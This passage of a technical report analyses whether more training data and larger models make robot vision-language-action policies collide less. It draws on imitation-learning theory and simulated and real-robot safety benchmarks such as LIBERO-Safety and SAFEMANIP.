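The elicited rates do not show that OpenVLA-OFT would do more harm in daily use. Suppose a hazard turned up in such an awkward position once in 1,000 tasks. At those rates, it would lead to 0.65 violations per 1,000 tasks with OpenVLA and 0.91 with OpenVLA-OFT. The newer policy would still be safer overall if the rest of its work produced over 0.26 fewer violations per 1,000 tasks than OpenVLA's. As with other staged hazards, estimating an everyday rate would require knowing how often each arrangement occurs in normal use.

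They also ran π0 and π0.5 on real Franka research arms, which had to put a cup, a carrot or a pear on a bowl. The policies normally succeeded at these tasks more than 90% of the time. The researchers then laid a knife on the target object and stood cups along the arm's path. The robot picked up the knife in the cup and pear tasks and knocked over the obstacle cups in the carrot and pear tasks. They report violations in more than 80% of attempts, with ten attempts per task. These trials confirm that the problem also occurs outside the simulator. But the researchers did not test a weaker policy on the real arms, so the trials don't show whether harm rises with success.

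### When harm does not get in the way of the task

Policies that succeed more often are most likely to do less harm when doing harm also spoils the task. Pham (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, tested this with simulated robots that follow spoken-style directions through buildings. In the usual set-up, a robot that hits a wall slides along it. In an alternative, the collision stops it from moving forward. Pham added a guard that steps in when a collision is likely. When collisions blocked the robot, the guard cut the number of steps with a collision by 62% to 98% and raised success by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points across five navigation policies. When the robot could slide, the guard left success unchanged, although more of the successes were free of collisions.

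If manipulation works the same way, a robot trained for success should learn to avoid a heavy table, because the table stops its arm. It has less reason to avoid a wine glass, which falls over, or a toddler's hand, which gives way. Its success rate would then be a good guide to how often it hits sturdy things, but a poor one to the collisions that matter most.

Once a policy succeeds almost every time, it can also learn little more from whether it succeeded. On one set of tabletop tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 99.5% of attempts, but 15% of its attempts were unsafe. Fan and colleagues collected 607 pairs of runs that began from the same position, one safe and one unsafe, and trained the policy to prefer the safe one. Averaged over three training runs, the share of unsafe attempts fell to 9.2%, and the success rate fell slightly to 98.7%. Training on success alone could not have taught the policy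 this preference, because both runs in every pair completed the task.

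## What policies trained on safe demonstrations do not learn

Ordinary training data seldom contains unsafe examples like those in the pairs that made π0.5 gentler, because the people who record demonstrations try not to hit anything and usually succeed. Their recordings show a robot arm going around a wine glass, but almost never an arm that has just touched one. They also contain few slipping objects or recoveries. A policy that only imitates these recordings may have no example to follow when an accident is about to happen.

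### The chance of recording a rare hazard

Suppose that a particular situation, such as a glass tipping against the gripper, occurs in a fraction $p$ of demonstrations. If the demonstrations are independent, the chance that it appears at least once among $N$ of them is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If $p$ is 1 in 100,000, a set of 10,000 demonstrations has a 9.5% chance of including a tipping glass, and a set of one million has a 99.995% chance. DROID's 76,000 recordings would have roughly an even chance. For hazards of this kind, collecting more data does supply the missing examples.

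A policy doesn't learn much from one appearance, though. If 1 in 100,000 demonstrations contains a tipping glass, a million would contain about ten, and the proportion would be the same in a dataset of any size. Training minimises the average error over all the data, so the policy could respond wrongly to all ten and its average error would barely change. The falling prediction error that Generalist reports is therefore compatible with no progress on tipping glasses. A larger model might have the capacity to fit the rare cases as well as the common ones, which is one reason to hope that model scale helps.

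When $p$ is small, the formula depends almost entirely on the product $pN$, so careful operators can cancel the effect of collecting more data. If a company records 100 times as many demonstrations, but better-trained operators tip glasses a hundredth as often, the chance of recording a tipped glass stays about the same. Operators take the most care to avoid the worst accidents. If they pinch somebody's finger in one demonstration in a billion, a million demonstrations have a 0.1% chance of including a pinched finger, and a 95% chance would take about three billion. If the company also discards every recording in which something went wrong, $p$ is zero, and the dataset will contain no accidents however large it grows.

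The robot's $p$ is usually higher than the operator's because the robot is less skilled. A policy that tips a glass once in 1,000 tasks does so 100 times as often as the operator in this example. Its own mistakes cause distribution shift, even if the kitchen is identical to the one in the recordings.

The formula is too pessimistic if the policy generalises. Suppose there are 100 similar situations, each with $p$ at 1 in 100,000, and an example of any one teaches the policy how to handle them all. About one demonstration in 1,000 would include one of these situations, so 10,000 demonstrations would contain about ten useful examples. A dataset's coverage therefore depends partly on how broadly the model generalises. That favours varied data and perhaps larger models, but generalisation only helps if the data contains a close enough example.

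### How small mistakes compound

A mistake can take a robot somewhere the operator never went, where it is more likely to make another. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting gap between imitator and expert can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound as

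$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Here $\pi$ is the imitator, $\pi^*$ is the expert, and $J$ is the expected total cost of a run of $T$ steps, where each step has a cost between 0 and 1. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is the chance that the imitator chooses a different action from the expert in a situation the expert would meet. Over $T$ steps, the chance of a first mistake is at most about $T\varepsilon$. In the worst case, the imitator never recovers and incurs a cost of 1 at every remaining step, for a total of at most $T$. Multiplying this total by the chance of a first mistake gives $T^2\varepsilon$.

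Ross and colleagues cite Kääriäinen's example of a program that predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. Suppose it errs once in 1,000 predictions when given the correct previous item. When it must use its own previous output instead, their formula gives an average of 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps and 17.7 in 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the mistakes.

This matters for scale because companies want robots to do longer tasks. If $\varepsilon$ follows the illustrative power law used earlier for Generalist's models, with an exponent of 0.2, a company that doubled the length of a task would have to cut $\varepsilon$ to a quarter to keep the worst-case bound constant. That would take about 1,000 times as much data. If mistakes grew only in proportion to length, the company would have to halve $\varepsilon$, which would take 32 times as much data.

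Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Developers first train a policy on ordinary demonstrations. They then run it and ask the expert what the right action would have been in each situation it reached. They add these answers to the dataset, retrain the policy and repeat. The data gradually fills up with the situations that the policy's own mistakes lead to. The guarantee becomes

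$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\varepsilon_{\text{own}}$$

plus a term that does not grow with $T$. The error rate $\varepsilon_{\text{own}}$ now covers situations that the policies themselves reached during training, which may be harder than the expert's. The factor $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

Growth is therefore linear only if the expert can recover from the robot's mistakes. If the robot nudges a cup, an operator can straighten it within a few steps, and $u$ is small. If the robot drops a cup that the task depends on, nobody can recover, and $u$ can be as large as the number of steps left, which makes growth quadratic again. Corrections are most useful for mistakes that someone can undo. To prevent breakage or injury, corrections have to cover the moments before the harm becomes unavoidable.

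DAgger also requires letting a partly trained policy make mistakes. Ross and colleagues tested it on a racing game and *Super Mario Bros.*, where a crash does no damage. In a kitchen, the robot would have to come close to breaking a glass before an operator could supply the right response.

### When plain imitation is enough

The quadratic growth is a worst case, and Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that plain imitation can avoid it. They train with the logarithmic loss that language models use, which penalises the policy for giving a low probability to the expert's action. Their proof considers whole runs instead of single steps. If a policy matches the expert at every step of a run, it never leaves the expert's path, so there is nothing to compound. Writing $V$ for the expected total reward of a run, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

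$$V(\pi^*) - V(\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest possible total reward, $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies that training chooses among. The length of the task does not appear. If the robot earns a reward at every step, $R$ grows with the length, but the growth is still only linear. Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, no interactive method such as DAgger can do better for every set of candidates.

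The result depends on three main assumptions:

- The expert always acts in the same way in the same situation. If not, the guaranteed gap shrinks only with the square root of $n$, and the data needed can again grow with the square of the task's length.
- The candidates include the expert's own policy. Otherwise, depending on how one measures the mismatch, the length of the task can multiply the remaining error.
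- The policy uses the same parameters at every step, as VLAs do. A separate policy for each step would make $\log|\Pi|$ grow with the length.

Human operators break the first assumption whenever they pour the same glass in two different ways. They may also break the second, because they can react to things the robot's cameras miss. In their experiments, Foster and colleagues met both assumptions by using a trained network as the expert and giving the imitator the same design. Longer runs then did not make imitation worse in a simulated walking task or an Atari game, but they did in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences need a more complex expert.

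Even when the assumptions hold, guaranteeing that harm is rare takes a lot of data. Suppose a run earns 1 if it causes no harm and 0 if it does. With only two candidate policies and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 3.5 million demonstrations to keep the extra risk of harm below 1 in 100,000. It requires more for a large network, which chooses among vastly more candidates. The formula gives an upper bound, so a real policy may do much better. Still, the theorem removes only the penalty for long tasks, and rare events remain hard to learn about. The guarantee also applies only where conditions match those in the demonstrations, so it doesn't cover a toddler walking in if that never happened during recording.

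### Why robots differ from language models

A language model can pick exactly the word an expert would have picked, but a robot arm that should move 20 millimetres will move 20.1 or 19.9. Because the arm always deviates a little, the argument about never leaving the expert's path no longer holds. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that in some control problems, the error in use relative to the error on the expert's data grows exponentially with the length of the task, which is much worse than quadratic growth. If a deviation grew by 10% at each step, for instance, one millimetre would become about 12 centimetres after 50 steps.

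Their main theorem covers stable systems, in which the effects of a disturbance die out by themselves. It assumes that the expert is smooth and deterministic, and that the imitator is smooth and either deterministic or adds the same random noise everywhere. The proof constructs two systems whose demonstrations the learner cannot tell apart. Each system's expert keeps that system stable but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would imitate the expert poorly, and any policy that imitates well risks destabilising the system it is actually in. If the system may be unstable, so that small disturbances can grow unless corrected, no method that learns only from recordings of the expert can rule out exponential growth.

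These are constructed worst cases, not measurements of real arms. Foster and colleagues' walking task also had continuous actions, yet errors did not grow with the task's length. Simchowitz and colleagues find ways around their own result for stable systems. A policy can commit to several actions at once, or use randomness that varies with the situation, as policies that refine noise into actions do. Plain imitation also works if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough around the usual path. On a simulated version of their hard stable problem, plain imitation drifted far off course. A noise-refining policy drifted less, and less still when it executed actions in chunks of four or eight. Sending no commands eventually beat every learned policy, because the system settled by itself.

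Most current VLAs already produce actions in chunks. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) show in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that this prevents errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable without feedback from the policy. An arm that receives target positions roughly meets this condition, because a fast low-level controller keeps pulling it towards each target. For other systems, they add random noise to the expert's commands during some of the recordings, so that the data includes the expert's responses to small disturbances without the repeated sessions that DAgger needs. In a simulated running task, enough noise worked about as well as DAgger. In a simulated humanoid, DAgger sometimes did worse than simple noise because the half-trained policy performed so badly that its runs provided little useful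 training data.

Neither action chunking nor random noise was designed to prevent harm, and both have drawbacks near fragile things and people. The robot does not respond to new images during a chunk, so longer chunks protect it against drift but delay its response to a wobbling wine glass or a moving hand, even if the arm itself is stable. Random noise teaches a policy to correct small deviations from the operator's path, but not what to do when a child reaches across that path. Deliberately disturbing a robot near a child to teach this would be dangerous.

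### Putting caution into the demonstrations

How the demonstrator behaves near people can matter as much as the number of demonstrations. In *MobileH2R*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a wheeled robot with an arm to take objects from a person. The demonstrations were a motion planner's successful runs in simulation. The planner had access to the simulated person's positions over the next 1.5 seconds and kept the robot clear of them. It also made the robot finish in front of the person, where they could see it. The researchers then removed each precaution in turn and retrained the policy. They also tried keeping both precautions but changing the training scenes.

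The table lists how often the policy touched the person in three sets of test scenes. In the first, the person walks up and hands over the object. In the second, the person might run, sit, dance or come downstairs. The third uses recordings of real hand movements. The averages are unweighted.

| Training demonstrations | Simple | Complex | Real hand movements | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both precautions, complex scenes | 6.6% | 20.5% | 5.6% | 10.9% |
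| No anticipation of the person | 9.0% | 26.9% | 10.5% | 15.5% |
| No requirement to finish in front | 13.7% | 31.0% | 14.6% | 19.8% |
| Both precautions, simple scenes | 7.3% | 26.8% | 9.0% | 14.4% |
| Both precautions, real hand movements | 24.0% | 51.5% | 25.0% | 33.5% |

The paper's main text reports a contact rate of 16.1% without anticipation, while its detailed results average 15.5%. By either figure, the policy touched people markedly more often when its demonstrator had not planned ahead. Policies can therefore learn caution from demonstrations that contain it.

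The variety of the demonstrations also mattered. The versions trained in different scenes each used 10,000 demonstrations, but those with real hand movements came from only 720 scenes, so they were much more repetitive. The policy trained on them touched people about three times as often as the one trained on complex scenes, even though it also ran out of time more often. This supports the advocates of scale if scale includes the variety of the data as well as the hours.

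Adding more demonstrations of the same kind seems to have helped less. Average success was 51.1% with 1,000 demonstrations from the complex scenes, 65.0% with 10,000 and 68.3% with 100,000. Wang, Chen and colleagues do not report contact rates for the smallest and largest sets. But every failed run counted as contact, a drop or a timeout, so going from 10,000 to 100,000 demonstrations can't have cut the contact rate by more than 3.3 percentage points unless drops or timeouts became more common. Having the planner look 1.5 seconds ahead cut the rate by at least 4.6 points.

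Even the best policy touched the person in about one run in nine, and in one in five when the person moved in complex ways. This may be partly because the planner knew the person's future movements, while the policy had to infer them from its cameras. The policy may also have strayed into positions that the planner's careful runs never reached. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. On a real robot, the policy completed 43 of 60 handovers, but the paper does not give a separate count of contacts.

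### Learning from collisions

Recording some collisions could fill any gap that safe demonstrations leave. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, using a small simulated robot that drives through cluttered rooms with a laser scanner. They collected 200,000 samples of driving by a trained policy rather than a person. Of these, 10% came from runs that ended in a collision and the rest from successful runs.

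A robot has difficulty learning from a collision by imitation, because the collision shows what it should not do without showing what it should have done. The researchers therefore used collisions only to train a critic, a network that estimates how well a run will turn out after a given action. The policy imitated only successful runs, giving more weight to actions the critic rated highly. In the plain mixture, the policy learned from both successful runs and collisions.

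| Method | Collision rate, all three rooms | Collision rate, hardest room |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of successes | 13.1% | 30.7% |
| Critic and policy, successes only | 12.3% | 27.4% |
| Critic and policy, collisions simply mixed in | 14.8% | 32.4% |
| Collisions for the critic only | 10.9% | 25.3% |

The largest improvement over imitation was 5.34 percentage points, in the hardest room. With 50 tasks and three trials per room, that is a difference of about eight collisions in 150 runs, and the spreads of the two results overlap. Of that improvement, 3.3 points came from adding a critic trained only on successes, and about 2 came from adding collision data. Across all rooms, collision data added 1.4 points. The evidence that it helped is therefore fairly weak, although results were better with it in all three rooms.

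Mixing the collisions in directly gave the worst results, even though the critic should have given low ratings to the actions that caused them. A low rating reduces an action's weight in training, but not to zero, so the policy still imitated those actions slightly. The better method also used collisions less often. It drew only 1.5% of the critic's training samples from them, while the plain mixture presumably drew about 10%, matching their share of the data. The experiment therefore cannot show which difference mattered more.

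### Accidental mistakes and corrections from fleets

Advocates of scale can reply that every large dataset includes some mistakes. Operators fumble and objects slip, and the recordings then show how a person recovers. Generalist's robot regrasped a washer, which suggests that a policy can learn some of this behavior. Deployed robots add data on their own mistakes and on how their human supervisors intervene.

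How well this works depends on how common the mistake is. Suppose, for illustration, that people fumble something once an hour, narrowly avoid hitting another person once in 10,000 hours, and injure someone once in a million. Generalist's 270,000 hours would then contain about 270,000 fumbles and 27 near-collisions, with about a one-in-four chance of any injury. A policy that learns from accidental mistakes therefore probably gets plenty of practice with slipping objects but very little with injuries such as crushed fingers.

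When a demonstrator makes a mistake by accident, the recording includes the action that caused it, so plain imitation teaches the mistake as well as the recovery unless somebody separates the two. Interventions are more useful because the robot makes the mistake and the person supplies only the response. They also begin in situations that the robot's own policy reached, which is the main advantage of DAgger.

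According to *RaC* (2025), adding more full expert demonstrations still leaves few examples of failures and unfamiliar situations, and unstructured interventions tend to balance recovery and task completion poorly. In its method, the operator first returns the robot to a familiar position, then demonstrates the part of the task that went wrong. The attempt then ends, so that more of the recording time goes to the early steps that later ones depend on. Physical Intelligence also used human corrections to train its π*0.6 model.

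Interventions still provide less supervision than DAgger requires. In DAgger, the expert labels every situation the policy reaches, but a supervisor intervenes only after noticing a problem. Mistakes that nobody notices in time, including accidents, therefore come with no correction. If the supervisor only presses a stop button, the recording shows that something was wrong but not what the robot should have done instead.

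Corrections also become scarcer as the policy improves. Suppose a policy nearly hits someone once in 100 hours and needs 100 corrected near-collisions to halve that rate. The first halving takes 10,000 hours. After ten halvings, near-collisions occur once in about 100,000 hours, and the next halving takes about 10 million. The example fleet of 100 robots would need about 51 years for that step, while a fleet of 10,000 would need about six months. A big enough fleet can therefore keep learning about increasingly rare mistakes, but only if people keep supervising robots that almost never need help.

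Staging hazards can reduce the number of demonstrations needed, as well as the number of test runs, because it raises $p$, the share of demonstrations that contain the hazard, instead of $N$, the total number. If one demonstration in 100 includes a moving dummy hand, a set of 10,000 contains about 100 examples of how to respond to it. At a $p$ of 1 in 100,000, the same number of examples would take 10 million demonstrations. But developers have to decide in advance which hazards to stage, and advocates of scale object to hand-written safety rules mainly because they require the same foresight.

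## Simulation tests of collision rates as data and models grow

Researchers can stage hazards in a simulator, in both the training data and the tests, without endangering anyone. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *LIBERO-Safety* and varied the number of demonstrations while keeping the model the same. They counted collisions as well as successes, so their benchmark is a fairly direct test of whether more data makes a policy safer.

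### Scenes with something in the way

A simulated robot arm does tabletop tasks, such as fetching a bowl, in four kinds of scene. It has to grasp objects by a suitable part, work beside a person, get around clutter on the table, or avoid a human hand holding an object in mid-air. Each kind has three levels of difficulty, with five tasks per level. The hardest level includes things missing from the benchmark's training data, such as new obstacles or hand positions.

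To produce the demonstrations, a person first marked a few key positions for each task, such as where to grasp and release. This took 1.8 minutes, compared with 7.4 for steering the robot by remote control. A motion planner that had the exact position of every obstacle then computed collision-free paths through those positions. Cui and colleagues randomly varied the layout, lighting, textures, camera position and starting pose. They generated 500 runs for each of the 40 tasks in the two easier levels, and human reviewers discarded the unsuitable ones. That left 19,664 demonstrations, all free of collisions, which the policies learned from by plain imitation.

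In the tests, an attempt ends as a failure as soon as the robot touches a protected object or presses on one too hard. Every success is therefore safe, and other attempts end in either a violation or a harmless failure, such as running out of time. Each attempt can also contain at most one collision, so the collision rate does not show what else the robot would have hit had it continued.

### Ten times as many demonstrations

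The scaling test used the hardest hand scenes, in which both the hand's pose and the object it held were new to the policy. When training data increased from 50 to 500 demonstrations per task, π0.5's collision rate fell from 12.7% to 10.0% of attempts, and its success rate rose from 48.9% to 51.3%. OpenVLA-OFT's collision rate fell from 20.0% to 11.7%. It was apparently tested in the same scenes, since its success rate with 500 demonstrations matches its published result for those scenes.

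Both changes are in the direction that advocates of scale would predict. The share of π0.5's attempts that failed without a collision stayed between 38% and 39%, so it did not become safer by doing less.

The improvement for π0.5 could easily be chance, though. The benchmark's protocol calls for ten trials of each of five tasks with each of three random seeds, or 150 attempts. If each collision rate comes from that many attempts, π0.5 had 19 collisions with the smaller dataset and 15 with the larger one. The 95% interval for the change then runs from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 5. For OpenVLA-OFT, it runs from a fall of about 16 points to almost no change. The average collision rate across the two policies, weighted equally, fell by 5.5 points, and the 95% interval for that change also only just excludes zero.

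The figure of 150 attempts is inferred and doesn't fit every published percentage. No whole number of collisions in 150 attempts gives 11.7%, although 35 in 300 does, and 48.9% fits neither total. A total of 450 would fit all four of π0.5's percentages, but even then the interval would run from a 7-point fall to a 1-point rise. The attempts may also be less independent than these calculations assume, because they cover only five tasks. With the full dataset, π0.5's success rate in these scenes had a standard deviation of 6.1 points across seeds, far more than the 2.4 points that the extra demonstrations seemed to add. However, both versions probably started from the same recorded positions, so comparing them scene by scene could give a more precise answer. Without that pairing, reliably detecting a fall from 12.7% to 10.0% would take about 2,200 attempts with each version, which is practical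 in a simulator but would be a lot on a real robot.

Even if the measured changes are real, progress is slow. Tenfold more data cut collisions by 42% for OpenVLA-OFT and by 21% for π0.5. The OpenVLA-OFT figure is close to the halving assumed in the illustration at the start of this report. If those proportions held as the data kept growing, cutting collisions to a tenth of their current rate would take about 20,000 times as many demonstrations for OpenVLA-OFT, or roughly 10 million per task, and about 4 billion times as many for π0.5. Two noisy points cannot establish a curve, and the true slope for π0.5 may well be steeper. But these results give little support to the claim that harm falls fast enough to matter in practice, and a policy that hits something in a tenth of such attempts still needs other protection.

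As with other staged hazards, these collision rates do not apply to ordinary housework. If a hand got in the way like this once in 1,000 household tasks, π0.5 would hit the hand about once in 7,900 tasks after the smaller training run and once in 10,000 after the larger one.

The test also covers only one kind of data growth. Both versions of π0.5 started from the same general pretraining, and Cui and colleagues varied only the task-specific demonstrations added afterwards. Robot companies mostly talk about pretraining data, and increasing that could have a different effect. The larger dataset was also more varied, because each demonstration has its own random layout and path. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of amount from that of variety.

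### What the demonstrations contain

Cui and colleagues also tested two sets of control policies. One set had no training on the benchmark's tasks, and the other had trained on demonstrations without the safety-critical obstacles.

| Training | π0.5, collisions | π0.5, successes | OpenVLA-OFT, collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on these tasks | 75.7% | 0.7% | 80.3% |
| Demonstrations without obstacles | 60.3% | 18.7% | 64.0% |
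| 50 per task, with obstacles | 12.7% | 48.9% | 20.0% |
| 500 per task, with obstacles | 10.0% | 51.3% | 11.7% |

The first two rows may not come from the same scenes as the last two, so we can't conclude that adding obstacles to the demonstrations cut π0.5's collision rate by nearly 50 points, while multiplying the number of demonstrations by ten cut it by less than 3. Cui and colleagues write only that all the control policies faced the same safety-critical test conditions. Collision rates vary between scenes. In the easiest clutter scenes, for example, the fully trained π0.5 collided in only 2.7% of attempts.

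A rougher comparison is possible without matching the scenes. Under the benchmark's stopping rule, an attempt with a collision cannot succeed, so the collision rate cannot exceed the failure rate. The fully trained π0.5 succeeded in 64% of attempts on average across the twelve groups of physical scenes, so it collided in at most 36%. Its collision rate was at most 49% in eleven of those groups. In the twelfth, the hardest grasping group, objects lie at unfamiliar angles and π0.5 succeeded only 35% of the time, so its collision rate could have been as high as 65%. Unless the controls came mainly from that group, training with obstacles reduced collisions by at least 11 percentage points, and probably by much more.

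The controls also suggest that learning a task and learning to avoid collisions are partly separate. Without task training, π0.5 completed about 3% of its collision-free attempts. After training without obstacles, it completed 47% of its collision-free attempts, not far below the 57% it reached with the full dataset in the hand scenes. It had apparently learned much of the task, yet it still collided in six out of ten attempts. This comparison is loose because the collision-free attempts may have been the easier ones.

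SafeLIBERO, the benchmark used in the earlier filter tests, gives similar results. Hu and colleagues and Wilkinson and colleagues both found that π0.5 without a filter collided in roughly four out of five attempts, even though it had already trained on the ordinary versions of the benchmark's tasks. Results on both benchmarks suggest that a policy can become good at moving objects without learning to avoid obstacles.

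Safe demonstrations can teach a robot to go around a hand if they show a hand in the way, which partly answers the earlier question of what such demonstrations can teach. π0.5 also seems to have learned more than a fixed detour. When Cui and colleagues removed all the obstacles from the clutter scenes, it took a direct path to the target instead of repeating the curved paths in its training data, though they give examples of this rather than counts. But someone had to choose hands and clutter as the hazards to include, so the result also supports those who want to add safety deliberately.

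Wilkinson and colleagues object that training on obstacle-rich data is costly and gives no hard guarantee, because safety gets worse when objects move or obstacles have new shapes. Cui and colleagues tested both changes in the easiest clutter scenes. π0.5's collision rate rose from 2.7% to 6.3% when the objects were rearranged, and to 3.3% when the obstacles were unfamiliar. If these rates also come from 150 attempts each, the increases amount to about five collisions and one collision, so either could be due to chance. The lack of a guarantee is harder to dispute, because a policy that imitated thousands of the planner's flawless runs still had collisions. The planner itself never collided and succeeded in 87% of attempts, which shows that the tasks can be done safely.

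### Fewer violations per task, but not per opportunity

Another test held the model fixed and changed its training data more drastically. Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEMANIP*, ran three versions of Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 on 50 tasks in simulated kitchens, with 50 attempts at each task. Software monitored every attempt for violations of safety rules, such as keeping a stable grip until release or not reaching into a half-open drawer. It also counted each occasion on which a rule applied, which they call a triggered event and which amounts to an opportunity to break the rule. If $V$ is the number of violations, $O$ the number of opportunities and $n$ the number of attempts, then

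$$\frac{V}{n} = \frac{O}{n}\times\frac{V}{O}$$

The first version of the policy trained on 482 hours of human demonstrations and 1,615 hours of synthetic ones, covering a wide range of kitchen tasks. The second trained only on 193 hours of demonstrations of the 50 test tasks, and the third trained on the first version's data and then on the second's. The success rate rose from 17.8% for the first version to 54.7% for the best version. Violations per opportunity hardly changed, staying between 0.049 and 0.055 with overlapping uncertainty intervals.

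Huang and colleagues conclude that training changed what the policy could do and which rules it broke, but not how often it broke a rule when it had the opportunity. This counts against the idea that policies become more careful as they become more capable. But violations per task matter more to someone sharing a kitchen with the robot, and these fell by 26% because opportunities to break a rule fell by the same amount. Success also tripled, so violations per completed task fell by about three-quarters.

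A policy can become safer by having fewer opportunities to break a rule. Failing policies retry, regrasp and bump into things, and the benchmark counts an unintended contact as an opportunity even if it is too brief to break the rule. Adding demonstrations of the test tasks halved these contact opportunities. Dividing violations by opportunities therefore understates the benefit of touching fewer things by accident.

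The more successful versions broke the rule against losing their grip less often, with the rate falling from 0.044 to 0.025 violations per opportunity. But they more often let objects or liquid miss the intended container, and that rate rose from 0.038 to 0.082. Violations involving drawers, cabinets and other enclosures appeared only after training on the test tasks. Even the best version broke at least one rule in 35.5% of attempts.

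This test does not isolate the effect of the amount of data, because the training sets also differed in their relevance to the test tasks. The 193 hours of demonstrations of those tasks appear to have produced more successes than over 2,000 hours of general kitchen data, although all three versions started from the same pretrained GR00T model. As in *LIBERO-Safety*, the content of the training data seems to have mattered more than the amount.

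Huang and colleagues also ran their monitors on successful human demonstrations in the same kinds of simulated kitchens. The monitors detected violations in 0.73% of rule checks on the demonstrations, compared with 6.6% for the policies tested. The policies therefore broke rules about nine times as often as the people, so occasional carelessness in the demonstrations can explain only a small part of the policies' violations.

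### New model generations

*LIBERO-Safety* compares two pairs of successive model generations, trained on the same demonstrations. Across its twelve groups of scenes, π0 safely completed an average of 15% of attempts, and π0.5 completed 64%. Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 safely completed 53%, and GR00T N1.6 completed 57%.

These success rates do not by themselves show that the newer models collided less. In the hardest hand scenes, π0 succeeded in only 0.7% of attempts, which could mean that it kept hitting the hand or that it rarely got anywhere near the target. The newer models also differed in much more than size:

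- **π0 and π0.5:** The newer model also predicts the next subtask in words, and its pretraining included more varied data. In the benchmark's own training, Cui and colleagues gave both models 30,000 steps, but with batches of 32 examples for π0 and 256 for π0.5. π0.5 therefore processed eight times as many examples, at twice the peak learning rate.
- **GR00T N1.5 and N1.6:** The network that produces actions grew from 16 layers to 32, and the new vision-language backbone handles images of different shapes without padding. N1.6 trained on about 13 million examples compared with 61 million for N1.5, but with stronger colour changes in the images and with the robot's own position often hidden.

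The two GR00T models do differ in size, and the larger one did slightly better after about a fifth as much task-specific training. But the new backbone or the changes in training could equally explain the gain.

Huang and colleagues tested the same two pairs along with a few other policies. On LIBERO's tabletop tasks, policies that succeeded more often committed fewer violations per opportunity (correlation −0.99). In the kitchens, policies that succeeded more often tended to commit more (+0.66), but with only five policies this could be chance. Huang and colleagues write that all five learned the kitchen tasks from the same set of demonstrations, but they also list the dataset for GR00T N1.6 as unpublished, so that policy's results can't be separated from the effect of whatever data Nvidia used.

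### The missing test of model size

None of these simulated studies isolates the effect of model size. To do that, researchers would have to train small and large versions of the same design on the same data in the same way, then count collisions. Part of the problem is that most robot benchmarks treat safety as at best one attribute among many, as Lyu and colleagues point out.

Factors other than model size can greatly affect how often a policy completes tasks safely. Cui and colleagues trained OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, which are the same size, on the same demonstrations but with different settings. OpenVLA completed 8% of attempts safely on average, and OpenVLA-OFT 54%.

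Surveys of many policies have a similar limitation. Fan and colleagues found that 15 policies with success rates above 90% on tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18% to 28% of attempts. This narrow range might mean that ordinary training stops improving safety once the success rate is high, or it might reflect the tasks or the chosen force limits. The policies also differ in too many ways to show what a larger version of any one would do.

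A cleaner test of data scale may be possible with *VLA-Arena* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which provides small, medium and large training sets for a benchmark of 170 tasks, some of them designed to test safety. On the safety tasks, it reports the total safety cost of the robot's actions as well as its success rate, so training the same model separately on each set would give three points on a curve of harm against data. Its tests of current VLAs found that the policies tended to memorise their training tasks and took little account of safety constraints. For model size, the phone-charger trials described at the start of this report are still the closest to a controlled comparison.

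## Failures, interventions and damage on real robots across model generations

Companies testing real robots mostly publish success rates, speeds and how long a robot worked without help. These figures show large gains in reliability from one model generation to the next, but provide little evidence about whether the newer models do less harm.

### From GEN-0 to GEN-1

Generalist reports that average success rose from 64% with GEN-0 to 99% with GEN-1. These averages match its results on three tasks. GEN-0 succeeded 50% of the time at servicing robot vacuums, 81% at folding boxes and 62% at packing phones, while GEN-1 succeeded 99% of the time at each. Generalist calls the comparison like for like but doesn't say how many trials it ran. If each 99% came from one failure in 100 attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%, but the improvement is probably too large to be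 chance.

Generalist also tested a version of GEN-0 without pretraining, which succeeded 2%, 13% and 42% of the time, an average of 19%. The rise from 19% to 64% is better evidence for the value of pretraining data than the rise from 64% to 99%, because GEN-1 also learned by trial and error and used new methods for running the model.

Generalist also showed GEN-1 packing blocks more than 1,800 times in a row without intervention. GEN-1 serviced vacuums and folded boxes more than 200 times each, packed phones more than 100 times and folded 86 T-shirts. Elite Robots (2026), which supplied robot arms for the project, called the block and box runs "flawless". But a robot can misplace a block and carry on without help. If all 1,800 attempts succeeded, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about one in 600, provided Generalist didn't pick its best run afterwards. This bound is only for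 packing failures, so it doesn't limit how often the arm might hit somebody.

Generalist also chose which tasks to show and acknowledges that some others it tried fell short of 99%. The newsletter *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2* asks how many fell short. Without that number, nobody can tell how well GEN-1 would do on a new task.

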